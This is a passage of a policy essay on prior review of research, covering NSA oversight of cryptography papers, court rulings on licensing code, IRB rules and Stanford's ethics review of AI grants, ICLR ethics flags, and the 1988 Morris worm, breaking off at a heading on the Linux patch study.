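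The officials worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. Then banks and other companies began to send valuable information by computer, and university researchers found new ways to protect it. One of these, public-key cryptography, lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

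### The secrecy order against George Davida

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included papers on new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the institute by letter that the speakers might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. But *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to make sure of the universities' legal support.

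In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order, which the NSA had requested under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If he disclosed the principles of his device to anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the order didn't give a reason, an end date or a way to appeal.

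The order was also hard to obey. Davida first heard about it by telephone, while several students waiting to see him listened. His department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He was supposed to give the government the names of people who had received the report, which would have brought his colleagues under the order too.

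Newspapers reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Bremer (1978) explained in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* that the applicants had not used the formal procedure for challenging the order. The university's administrators had apparently used their own contacts to get it lifted. An inventor who had no chancellor to write letters on their behalf might have waited much longer.

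Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the secrecy order on Davida's patent application a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. A middle manager had made the decision and the agency had no internal way to challenge it, so Inman set up a higher-level committee to check such requests. But he denied that the order had threatened academic freedom. In his view, someone who applies for a patent intends to share an idea only for profit, and the NSA would not have sought a secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal instead.

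Inman was right that the act applied only to patent applications, and it rarely affected independent inventors. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried security markings. Still, the order on Davida's application stopped him from discussing his own research, whatever his reason for wanting a patent. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

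The new committee didn't solve the problem either. When its members disagreed about a cheap voice scrambler that engineers in Seattle had invented, Inman personally approved a secrecy order. He told the journal *Science* that officials who are uncertain should "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted that order too, in October 1978.

### The NSA's case for secrecy

Inman gave the *Science* interview to seek a compromise with academics. It was the first press interview by any NSA director, and he followed it in January 1979 with a public speech. He described two dangers. If American academics discovered how to break a type of cipher that a foreign government was using, that government would read their papers and switch to a better one, and the NSA would lose a source of intelligence. Academics might also rediscover the principles behind the US government's own codes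 and help others to break them.

These fears were reasonable. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that American codebreakers had helped win the Battle of Midway and that the NSA had been first to warn of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Governments also replace coding equipment slowly. Wallerstein reports that some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A paper published in the meantime could shorten their useful lives by decades. Penalties after publication would be of little use, because foreign governments would already have read the paper, and a trial might reveal even more.

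Outsiders couldn't check the NSA's judgment that a paper was dangerous, because the agency might have to reveal which codes it could break to prove it. Secrecy also created security risks, since American companies needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) summarizes a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review, which concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually make the country less secure.

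Inman thought academic cryptography could benefit the government as well as business, and he did not want to stop it. In the speech, he proposed that any restrictions on publishing within the United States cover only a central core of critical information. Under his proposal, the government would have to prove its case, get a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money. These limits would have given Davida far more protection than the Invention Secrecy Act did. However, someone would still have had to decide what belonged in the central core, and the NSA was the only part of the government with much expertise in cryptography.

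From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent grant proposals on cryptography to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of a well-known public-key system, that it would not fund parts of his research. The NSA had judged that publishing the likely results would harm national security, and it wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funding if he objected.

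The NSF approved the grant in December, but required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw these terms, it negotiated different ones for his colleague Ronald Rivest. MIT was already sending all its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time, so it apparently objected only to having to wait for the NSA's answer.

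### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. Davida was also a member.

The NSA asked for a law that would either make authors submit papers before publication or punish them afterward for publishing harmful material. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not tell how much secrecy was really necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial instead, which worked like this:

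1. The NSA would consult the relevant professional societies and announce which topics it wanted to see.
2. Authors would send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
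5. Authors and journals could ignore the whole process, including the final advice.

The appeal committee was not very independent, since government officials chose all its members. But this mattered less than it would have in a compulsory scheme, because an author who lost an appeal could still publish.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real coding systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. His first objection seems especially strong for mathematics, because a faster way to factor large numbers is both a result in number theory and a way to attack some public-key ciphers.

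By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein says everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but does not describe any changes to the papers. Pierce calls the scheme a failure and quotes the journalist James Bamford's judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. This looks exaggerated, because the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. The better criticism is that the authors most likely to refuse changes could choose not to submit.

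The NSA worried that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, presumably because a journal's reviewers could read a dangerous paper before the NSA had finished reviewing it. Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce stricter laws if researchers didn't cooperate. The trial seems to have lapsed without becoming the compulsory system that Davida feared.

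The scheme would be hard to copy for AI. According to Wallerstein, it was workable because of unusual conditions, including a field of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other and a government agency that understood their work in detail. AI has far more researchers and papers, and much of the expertise is in private companies.

### The safeguards in Freedman v. Maryland

US arms export rules already provided a compulsory system. They treated encryption as a munition and defined "export" so broadly that telling a foreigner about a method could count. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that these rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The advice was not binding, and the rules survived into the 1990s. By then, researchers who challenged the rules could rely on a legal precedent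 from a case about a film.

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a board may care less about free expression than a court does. If an appeal is slow or expensive, many exhibitors will give up and the board's decision will stand. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, but one exhibitor had waited six months for that result.

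The Court held that a state may require people to submit films in advance only if the procedure has three safeguards:

1. **A short deadline.** Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant a license or go to court to stop the film.
2. **The burden on the censor.** The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, so the exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it does.
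3. **Prompt access to a court.** A judge must make the final decision quickly, because only a court can impose a lasting ban.

Two justices thought no censorship of films was acceptable, however quick, which is close to Hamburger's view of licensing words. The majority's approach is more useful to someone designing a review system, because those justices identified what makes licensing dangerous and tried to fix it.

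### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He described his method in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it told him he needed an export license for all three. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that he could publish the paper.

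During the case, the government moved these controls to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author kept foreigners from getting it. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to mathematicians' equations, because cryptographers write it to explain their ideas precisely to each other. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that a computer can't use source code until someone translates it into machine instructions, and that speech keeps its protection even if it also does something useful. The judges added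 that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech. Much as they predicted, people now direct AI agents in plain English, so a power to license any text that a machine can act on would cover ordinary sentences.

The majority then applied the Freedman safeguards. Officials had ninety days to decide on a license or refer the application to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral. An applicant who was refused a license could not go to court. These two failures were enough to decide the case, so the judges didn't decide whether the government also had to start the court proceedings. A direct and immediate danger to the country might have justified a restraint even without the safeguards, but the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would create one.

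Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that encryption code was mainly a tool, since programmers can turn it into a working program with a few keystrokes and most people who want it have no interest in reading it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Nelson was probably right about most users, but Snuffle was a poor example of such a tool, because Bernstein had left out an essential component and the code could not encrypt anything until somebody added it. Bernstein wrote it partly to make the political point that the government controlled encryption programs but not the freely available functions from which anyone could build them.

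In a September 1999 order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case went back to the trial court in 2000 and ended in 2003, when the judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake that a plaintiff needs to sue.

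Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute when he wanted to put encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department said that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but that he would need a license to export an electronic version. The distinction made it easier to control ready-to-use programs, but it gave little protection against a foreign intelligence service, which could type the printed code into a computer.

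In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it held that courts should consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them. Because the rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing system was constitutional.

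Junger established in one region of the country that source code is protected speech, and the withdrawn Bernstein opinion is a persuasive argument that licensing it without safeguards is unconstitutional. Neither case proves that the government may not license code at all, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

### Why the controls weakened

The government never publicly conceded that the NSA's fears were mistaken, and the fears may have been justified. If a foreign government changed its codes after reading an American paper, the public would probably never learn of it. But the controls became harder to justify as the knowledge spread. The secrecy order against Davida covered material that was already in print, and Snuffle used a type of function that was already widely known. In such cases, a license requirement burdens the researcher and does little to keep the method from anyone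 else.

The compulsory controls also met much stronger resistance than the voluntary scheme. Researchers sent dozens of papers to the NSA when they could ignore its advice, but they went to newspapers, Congress and the courts when officials could punish them for publishing. This suggests that people who worry about dangerous AI findings could get some cooperation by offering authors expert advice. Such advice would not stop an author determined to publish.

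### Reviewing a run instead of a publication

Review of a live experiment would avoid several of these problems. Restricting another paper about a cipher protects very little once everyone knows how the cipher works. But each run of a self-improving agent on the open internet could damage other people's computers, even if everyone knew how to build one. A university would therefore still have a reason to check its own runs, although it could not stop people elsewhere from running the same agent without review.

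Reviewers of AI experiments could also explain their objections. The NSA often couldn't give its reasons without revealing secrets, so authors had to trust its judgment. By contrast, a reviewer who finds that an agent can reach the university's payroll system, for example, can usually say so, and the researcher can check the claim and close the connection.

The Bernstein decision also strengthens the legal case for reviewing program runs instead of code. The judges contrasted the encryption rules with a law that requires building permits. A newspaper needs a permit for a new printing plant, but so does everyone else who builds, and officials get few chances to use the permits for censorship. A rule for anyone who runs a program that could spread to strangers' machines would resemble the building permit law.

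The Freedman safeguards are worth copying even where the Constitution doesn't require them. A deadline would prevent the open-ended delays that researchers complain about with IRBs, and an outside appeal would help someone whose reviewers dislike the project. The burden of proof is harder to transfer. A film can open if the censor misses the deadline, and the state can still prosecute the exhibitor later, but letting an agent that might copy itself across the internet run because reviewers were late could cause damage that nobody can undo. It would be safer for a missed deadline to send the decision to someone else who also has a short deadline.

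## Judging effects on society: the federal bar and Stanford's review of AI proposals

The NSA reviewed cryptography papers for what foreign governments might do with the findings. Under federal rules in place since 1981, IRBs, by contrast, are supposed to leave "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" out of a study's risks. The regulation, published in the eCFR, gives effects on public policy as an example.

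In 2020, Stanford University began reviewing AI research for many of the effects that IRBs must ignore. A faculty panel discusses each project's risks to society with the applicants, who can't receive certain grants until the review is over.

### Why IRBs must ignore long-range effects

The clause on long-range effects came from the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report. HHS (1981) adopted it and explained that boards should consider only what might result from conducting the research. In the same rules, HHS dropped a proposal that boards judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Members of the public had objected that boards lacked the expertise and might stifle innovative research, and HHS decided that peer review already assessed methods.

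An economist might want to ask employers whether a higher minimum wage would make them hire fewer people. The interviews are unlikely to hurt the employers, but the findings might help defeat a law that would have raised many workers' pay, or help pass one that puts some workers out of a job. A board that counted these effects would need an opinion on the minimum wage before it could decide whether to allow the interviews. The clause protects inquiry by making that opinion irrelevant, although the boards in Ceci's experiment often gave political reasons for refusing proposals.

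A reader commenting on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research ethics, described the same danger. The reader recalled a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. The example was awkward for the reader's own argument that boards should consider the later effects of research.

The clause, however, lets a board weigh the importance of the expected knowledge but not the harm that people might do with it. A board could approve a study partly because it might improve cancer care, yet it would have to ignore the chance that insurers will use the results to refuse treatment. The best defense of this rule is that other people can deal with the uses of knowledge later. Legislators can reject a bad law whatever an economist finds, and a regulator can ban a harmful product. The defense is weaker for knowledge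 that someone could misuse in secret, such as a recipe for a poison.

The clause also covers only the hazards of the knowledge an experiment produces, so it doesn't stop reviewers from asking whether the experiment itself could injure a bystander. The Common Rule's approval criteria mention only risks to subjects, but institutions must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". A university could therefore review what a live AI agent might do to strangers' computers without violating the clause.

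### The 2025 dispute over harm to groups

AI has made some research ethicists doubt the clause. In PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, the organization's executive director, explained why IRBs review so little AI research. Companies hold much of the data, and much of the rest is anonymous or already public. The people most at risk are usually those the system is later used on, not those whose records trained it. Hurley's example is a program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending to measure medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had spent less, and the program underestimated their needs.

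Hurley thought academic freedom was compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for how people use their work, but left open whether IRBs or some other body should ask this of them. The *American Journal of Bioethics* took up the question in early 2025. Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025) argued in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* that boards should systematically consider harm to groups. For example, a genetic study might lead employers to see members of an ethnic group, including those who never took part, as likely to fall ill.

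Chapman and colleagues wanted the government to reconsider three parts of the Common Rule: how boards weigh risks and benefits, what researchers must tell participants, and when boards may waive consent. They called for more debate and research before anyone settled on new rules. Their article drew fifteen commentaries and an editorial, according to *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), the reply to their critics.

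In the same issue, *Research and Reasons* (2025) defended the clause on long-range effects. The gun-control anecdote is one reason to keep it. In the editorial *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) took a middle position. They accepted that researchers should foresee and prevent group harms, but didn't want IRBs to be involved. Three of the four work on Stanford's review, which they offered as an alternative, so they weren't neutral about who should do the work.

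Their best argument is that even an accurate warning on a consent form can't protect people from harm to their group. Someone who reads that a genetic study might stigmatize their group can refuse to join, but the study will still expose them to the stigma if enough other members take part. It also isn't obvious who belongs to the group or who can speak for it, particularly when researchers create the group themselves by sorting data.

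This argument doesn't count against boards weighing group harm on their own. Waeiss and colleagues' case against that was that IRBs are overworked and underfunded, and that their members have too little training and sometimes don't know the rules they apply. More money could fix some of this. But a well-trained board would still have to decide which social outcomes are harmful, and it could stop a study completely if it disliked the likely outcome.

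Most countries seem less worried about this than the United States. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) compared the rules of 22 countries. Eight require ethics committees to consider a biomedical study's effects on society, thirteen allow it, and only the United States forbids it. Canada is among the eight, although its policy also makes academic freedom a guiding principle.

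The comparison shows that the American bar is unusual, but not that it is a mistake. Ten of the thirteen countries that allow such review have no explicit rule for or against it, and French committees don't commonly do it. Rothstein and colleagues also found that in most countries it is generally unknown how often or how carefully committees consider these effects, or whether doing so changes anything.

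### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began as a partnership with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants for AI research. Its organizers chose grants because most AI research at Stanford needs no IRB approval but researchers are often looking for money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, described the process:

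1. Applicants send HAI a statement with their grant proposal, usually a page or more. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes those it wants to fund to the ESR panel, whose members come from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
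3. At least two panelists read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments but not the rating.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects straight away and asks the other applicants to respond.
5. The panel's chairs exchange messages with those applicants, or meet them, to work out how to reduce the risks.
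6. The panel tells HAI whether it recommends funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

One large proposal was for an AI tutor. The panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, and whether the data would include a wide enough range of students. It also worried that a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled would focus on those likely to stay anyway. The researchers agreed to design the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups. They said the problem with rewarding enrollment was part of what they wanted to study, and promised to consult experts on fairness in education.

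The panel had less control over a project on sensing stress at work, which employers or governments could use for surveillance. The researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but not what would happen once companies sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but companies that want to monitor their staff can ignore them.

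### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, or 39% of the total. Three seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. The most common was harm to particular groups, such as poorer people who couldn't use a new tool. Not every point was good. Panelists asked one team how it would share its findings on sea-level rise with indigenous communities near the ice sheets. The researcher answered that living near an ice sheet didn't make a community's sea level change more, and the panel dropped the matter. The researcher was pleased to deal with people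 who could accept an answer, instead of a form that had to be filled in.

The organizers surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects, and 26 people from 23 projects replied. All were willing to go through the process again, though some only if they had to. Fifteen (58%) agreed that the review had influenced their project's design, five of them only "somewhat". The journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. Among the six respondents whom the panel had asked to respond to its concerns, four (67%) agreed. The survey left out the six large projects, all of which had to answer the panel's concerns.

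Nearly all of the 16 researchers interviewed said the process had made them think harder about their work's effects, but only four could name something specific they had changed. Six others expected changes later. Several wanted more help, because they had to find faults in their own project without guidance on the form about where to look, and they couldn't always tell from the comments how serious a concern was.

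One engineer found the last round of questions "busy work" and couldn't see how the ESR differed from an IRB. The organizers admitted that this was partly their fault. Within a year, the ESR had started to duplicate the work of IRBs. Fourteen of the 35 seed applicants had written about matters that belong to IRBs, such as participants' consent, and panelists had asked about these matters too.

### The organizers' lessons after five years

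In November 2024 the organizers described five years of experience in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had asked for advice on research ethics. By then, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. The most common risks in HAI projects were:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in data or results | 80% |
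| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making inequalities worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions in the tool | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the design | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

Nearly all of these concern the effects of a tool once other people use it, rather than what an experiment might do while it is running. Someone testing a self-improving agent on the open internet could give good answers about bias and inequality without mentioning that the agent is online.

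The organizers had learned to give applicants more specific questions, such as who could suffer if the tool failed. They had also found it more useful to examine a technology in a particular setting than to ask whether it was dangerous in general. A program that diagnoses cancer raises different problems in a clinic than in an insurance office. The organizers also saw value in making the process compulsory, because a voluntary one would mainly attract researchers who already cared about ethics.

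One project shows how the review can help when a danger is serious. Researchers planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the ESR form, they realized that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publicize the program's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for more help. The ESR then began work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. An IRB would probably never have reviewed the project, and if it had, it would have had to disregard the risk of misuse under the clause on long-range effects.

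The organizers suggested that the NSF ask applicants to describe possible harms to society in the statement where they already describe benefits, and that it add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. They thought this might take less time than creating a separate process. Faculty time is an obstacle, because faculty members have to read every proposal. Bernstein and colleagues had estimated that staff or junior researchers could clear about half of the proposals without the faculty panel. Waeiss and colleagues worried that a larger system would turn into a checklist.

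### What the Stanford evaluation did not measure

Nobody has measured whether the ESR reduced harm. The first-year evaluation took place when many projects had barely started. It had no comparison group of similar unreviewed projects and no record of what researchers thought about ethics beforehand. The 2024 letter counts risks that people raised but not harms that occurred. It explains that the ESR informs the funder when a project's risks seem too great for its benefits, but doesn't report how often this has happened.

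Some of the survey answers are easy to misread as evidence of safety. For example, 73% of respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. That could be because the project had become safer, or because the researchers had learned to describe it more carefully or had dropped a part that was controversial but harmless.

The evaluation also can't show whether researchers avoided topics they expected the panel to dislike. The survey went only to people whose projects HAI already wanted to fund. Some interviewees said they had applied partly because of the ethics review, which probably made the responses more favorable. Anyone who didn't apply because of the review would not appear in the results. Comparing who applied and what they proposed before and after 2020 would have provided some evidence.

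The organizers also did not test the panelists' consistency by sending the same proposal to separate groups, as Ceci had done with IRBs. They believed that different panelists would feel a similar level of concern, but had not checked whether the panelists would raise the same objections.

### Ethics flags at conferences

AI conferences review ethics at the end of a project, when researchers submit their paper. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, a reviewer can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

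*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) examined what authors did after their submissions were flagged. The study was possible because ICLR publishes rejected papers and their reviews. The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions and checked by hand that each was the same project, which gave them 446 pairs of original and later versions. For each pair, they compared how the two versions handled the part the reviewer had objected to.

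| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly in wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experimental design | 5 | 1.1% |

The authors had therefore not changed the work itself in 83% of cases. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One of the three called review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

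The study didn't test whether the 370 objections behind the 83% figure were valid, and usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Some objections may have needed only a clearer explanation. The study also misses both flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers had the most influence, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 17% who changed their work may have done so for unrelated reasons. The result is still strong evidence that a flag on a rejected paper rarely leads to a visible change in the research.

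Timing explains part of this. Researchers have usually collected their data and run their experiments by the time a reviewer sees the paper. A conference can limit the danger from the resulting knowledge by declining to publish, but it can't prevent harm that the experiment may already have done, such as damage to somebody's computers.

Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and how they responded. This seems reasonable if an independent reviewer then looks at the concern afresh, as Nishi and colleagues suggest, because otherwise one reviewer's mistake could count against a paper for years. They also suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before authors may submit the full paper. That would catch problems sooner, but it would turn peer review into a form of prior review. AI researchers would also find it hard to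 avoid if the main conferences all adopted it, since their careers depend on publishing there.

### Whether coaching tied to money is permission

Stanford's organizers describe the ESR as coaching. They say it does not threaten academic freedom, because a researcher who dislikes the process can look for money elsewhere. The AAUP argued similarly in 2001 that scholars have no right to federal money free of safety conditions. Nobody at Stanford forbids a project that the panel has declined to support, so the ESR is not licensing in the full sense.

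For the grant, though, the ESR is a kind of permission, even if its tone is friendly. The money doesn't arrive until the panel has finished, and applicants know that the panel can advise HAI not to fund them. The organizers noticed that panelists tended to act as reviewers rather than coaches.

The reply that researchers can find money elsewhere also gets weaker as more funders adopt this kind of review. A Stanford computer scientist who objects to HAI's panel can apply to the NSF today. If the NSF adopted the organizers' advice and other universities copied the ESR, the same scientist might be able to get funding only from a company. Bernstein and colleagues saw this problem and proposed that the panel publish the principles it uses. That would help applicants predict its decisions, but it wouldn't give them more places to apply.

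A more serious difficulty is that "harm to society" can mean almost anything. The AAUP was defending conditions that protect research subjects from injury, and people mostly agree about what an injury is, but not about what is bad for society. The NIH officials who cut off the Alzheimer's study as "DEI-related research" may well have believed that such research was harmful. Reviewers who shared that belief could use Stanford's form to ask for changes to the same study, and the researchers would find no good answer to them in the form. The list of harms can also grow, and there are already proposals to review computing research for environmental damage.

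In the first year, one engineering team responded to a strong reaction from the panel by considering whether to make privacy its main research question, with its original work on buildings as just one application. The team seemed glad of the advice, and researchers often change their questions after talking to colleagues. But the panel could delay the team's funding, and the choice of research question is close to the center of what academic freedom protects.

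Stanford could make the panel's review purely advisory. Applicants would still have to write a statement, read the panel's comments and reply, but HAI would then release the money whatever the panel thought of the reply. Every applicant would get the panel's advice, including those who would never have volunteered for it. The panel supported all 41 proposals in the first year, so this would not have changed any of its recommendations.

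A panel without power over researchers would probably get fewer commitments from them, and some of the missing ones would be worth having, as with the toxic chemicals. The ICLR study suggests that authors make concessions to people who have power over them and often forget them afterward. The ESR planned to check its agreements through annual grant reports. The European Research Council goes further, according to Waeiss and colleagues, and writes researchers' commitments into the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues.

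Twenty of the 26 reviewed researchers who answered a survey agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be given the power to reject proposals, although HAI had already chosen their projects by then. In the interviews, engineers were more hesitant. One argued that worries about a study's outcome could make the study more important to do, but allowed that sometimes "the research itself is problematic". On that view, a panel should be able to reject a project that would hurt people during the work, but should only give advice when the concern is what others might later do with the findings.

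## University computing experiments that harmed or could harm outsiders

Some computing experiments cause harm while they are still running, to people who have never heard of the research, unlike the harms that Stanford's panel mostly considers. In 1988 a Cornell student's program jammed computers across the United States. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system. More recently, academic researchers have built AI agents that rewrite their own code. Advocates of extending prior review to computing must show that it would have helped in cases like these, which is harder than showing that something went wrong.

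### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year PhD student in computer science at Cornell, began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. He wanted to show that security on computer networks was weak, according to *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), a federal appeals court's ruling in his criminal case. The worm guessed passwords and exploited flaws in common programs, including one that delivered email. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

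The worm would be noticed if too many copies built up on one machine, so Morris programmed it to check whether each computer already had a copy and normally not to install another if it did. But he realized that programmers could block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a machine was already infected. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, records that one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in a single night. If every attempt had led to that check, and one in seven new copies had kept running regardless of the result, the machine would have gained about 32 extra copies. Morris had also expected shutdowns to clear the copies, but computers were shut down only every week or two,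 and they filled up with copies within hours.

Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. He soon saw that it was spreading much too fast, but he had given it no way to stop. He telephoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning that explained how to block the worm. The worm had overloaded so many machines that the warning took more than a day to get through. By then programmers at Berkeley, Purdue and elsewhere had worked out remedies themselves.

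The usual figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm is little more than a guess. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines, which somebody then applied to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The $100,000 figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time. Cornell's investigators called an estimate of $96 million grossly exaggerated and self-serving, according to Geymont's *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (1989).

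The worm destroyed no files. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased them, or secretly altered data for weeks.

Cornell's provost appointed a commission to investigate the Morris worm. According to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), the commission concluded that Morris had acted alone and with "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It rejected the argument that the worm had usefully drawn attention to security, since computer scientists already knew about such flaws and making people think about locks does not excuse burglary. But it found that Morris had been exploring network security with "no clear ground rules" and no clear guidance from his mentors, and it urged Cornell to write a university-wide policy on computer abuse. Cornell suspended him for at least a year. In 1990 a jury convicted him, and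 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

A review committee would probably not have stopped Morris, because a student who disguises where his program came from is unlikely to submit it for review first. It is also unclear whether the worm was research. The commission thought it might have been "unfocused intellectual meandering", and Spafford complained that people were defending Morris's motives without knowing what they were.

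If Cornell had required students to run self-copying programs only on isolated machines, and had provided some, that rule might have done more than a review committee to prevent the harm. Morris could have released the worm on a few dozen computers connected only to each other and watched the copies accumulate. Federal officials told Spafford that Cornell's records showed early versions of the worm being tested on campus machines, so Morris may have been willing to test it this way.

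### The Linux patch study

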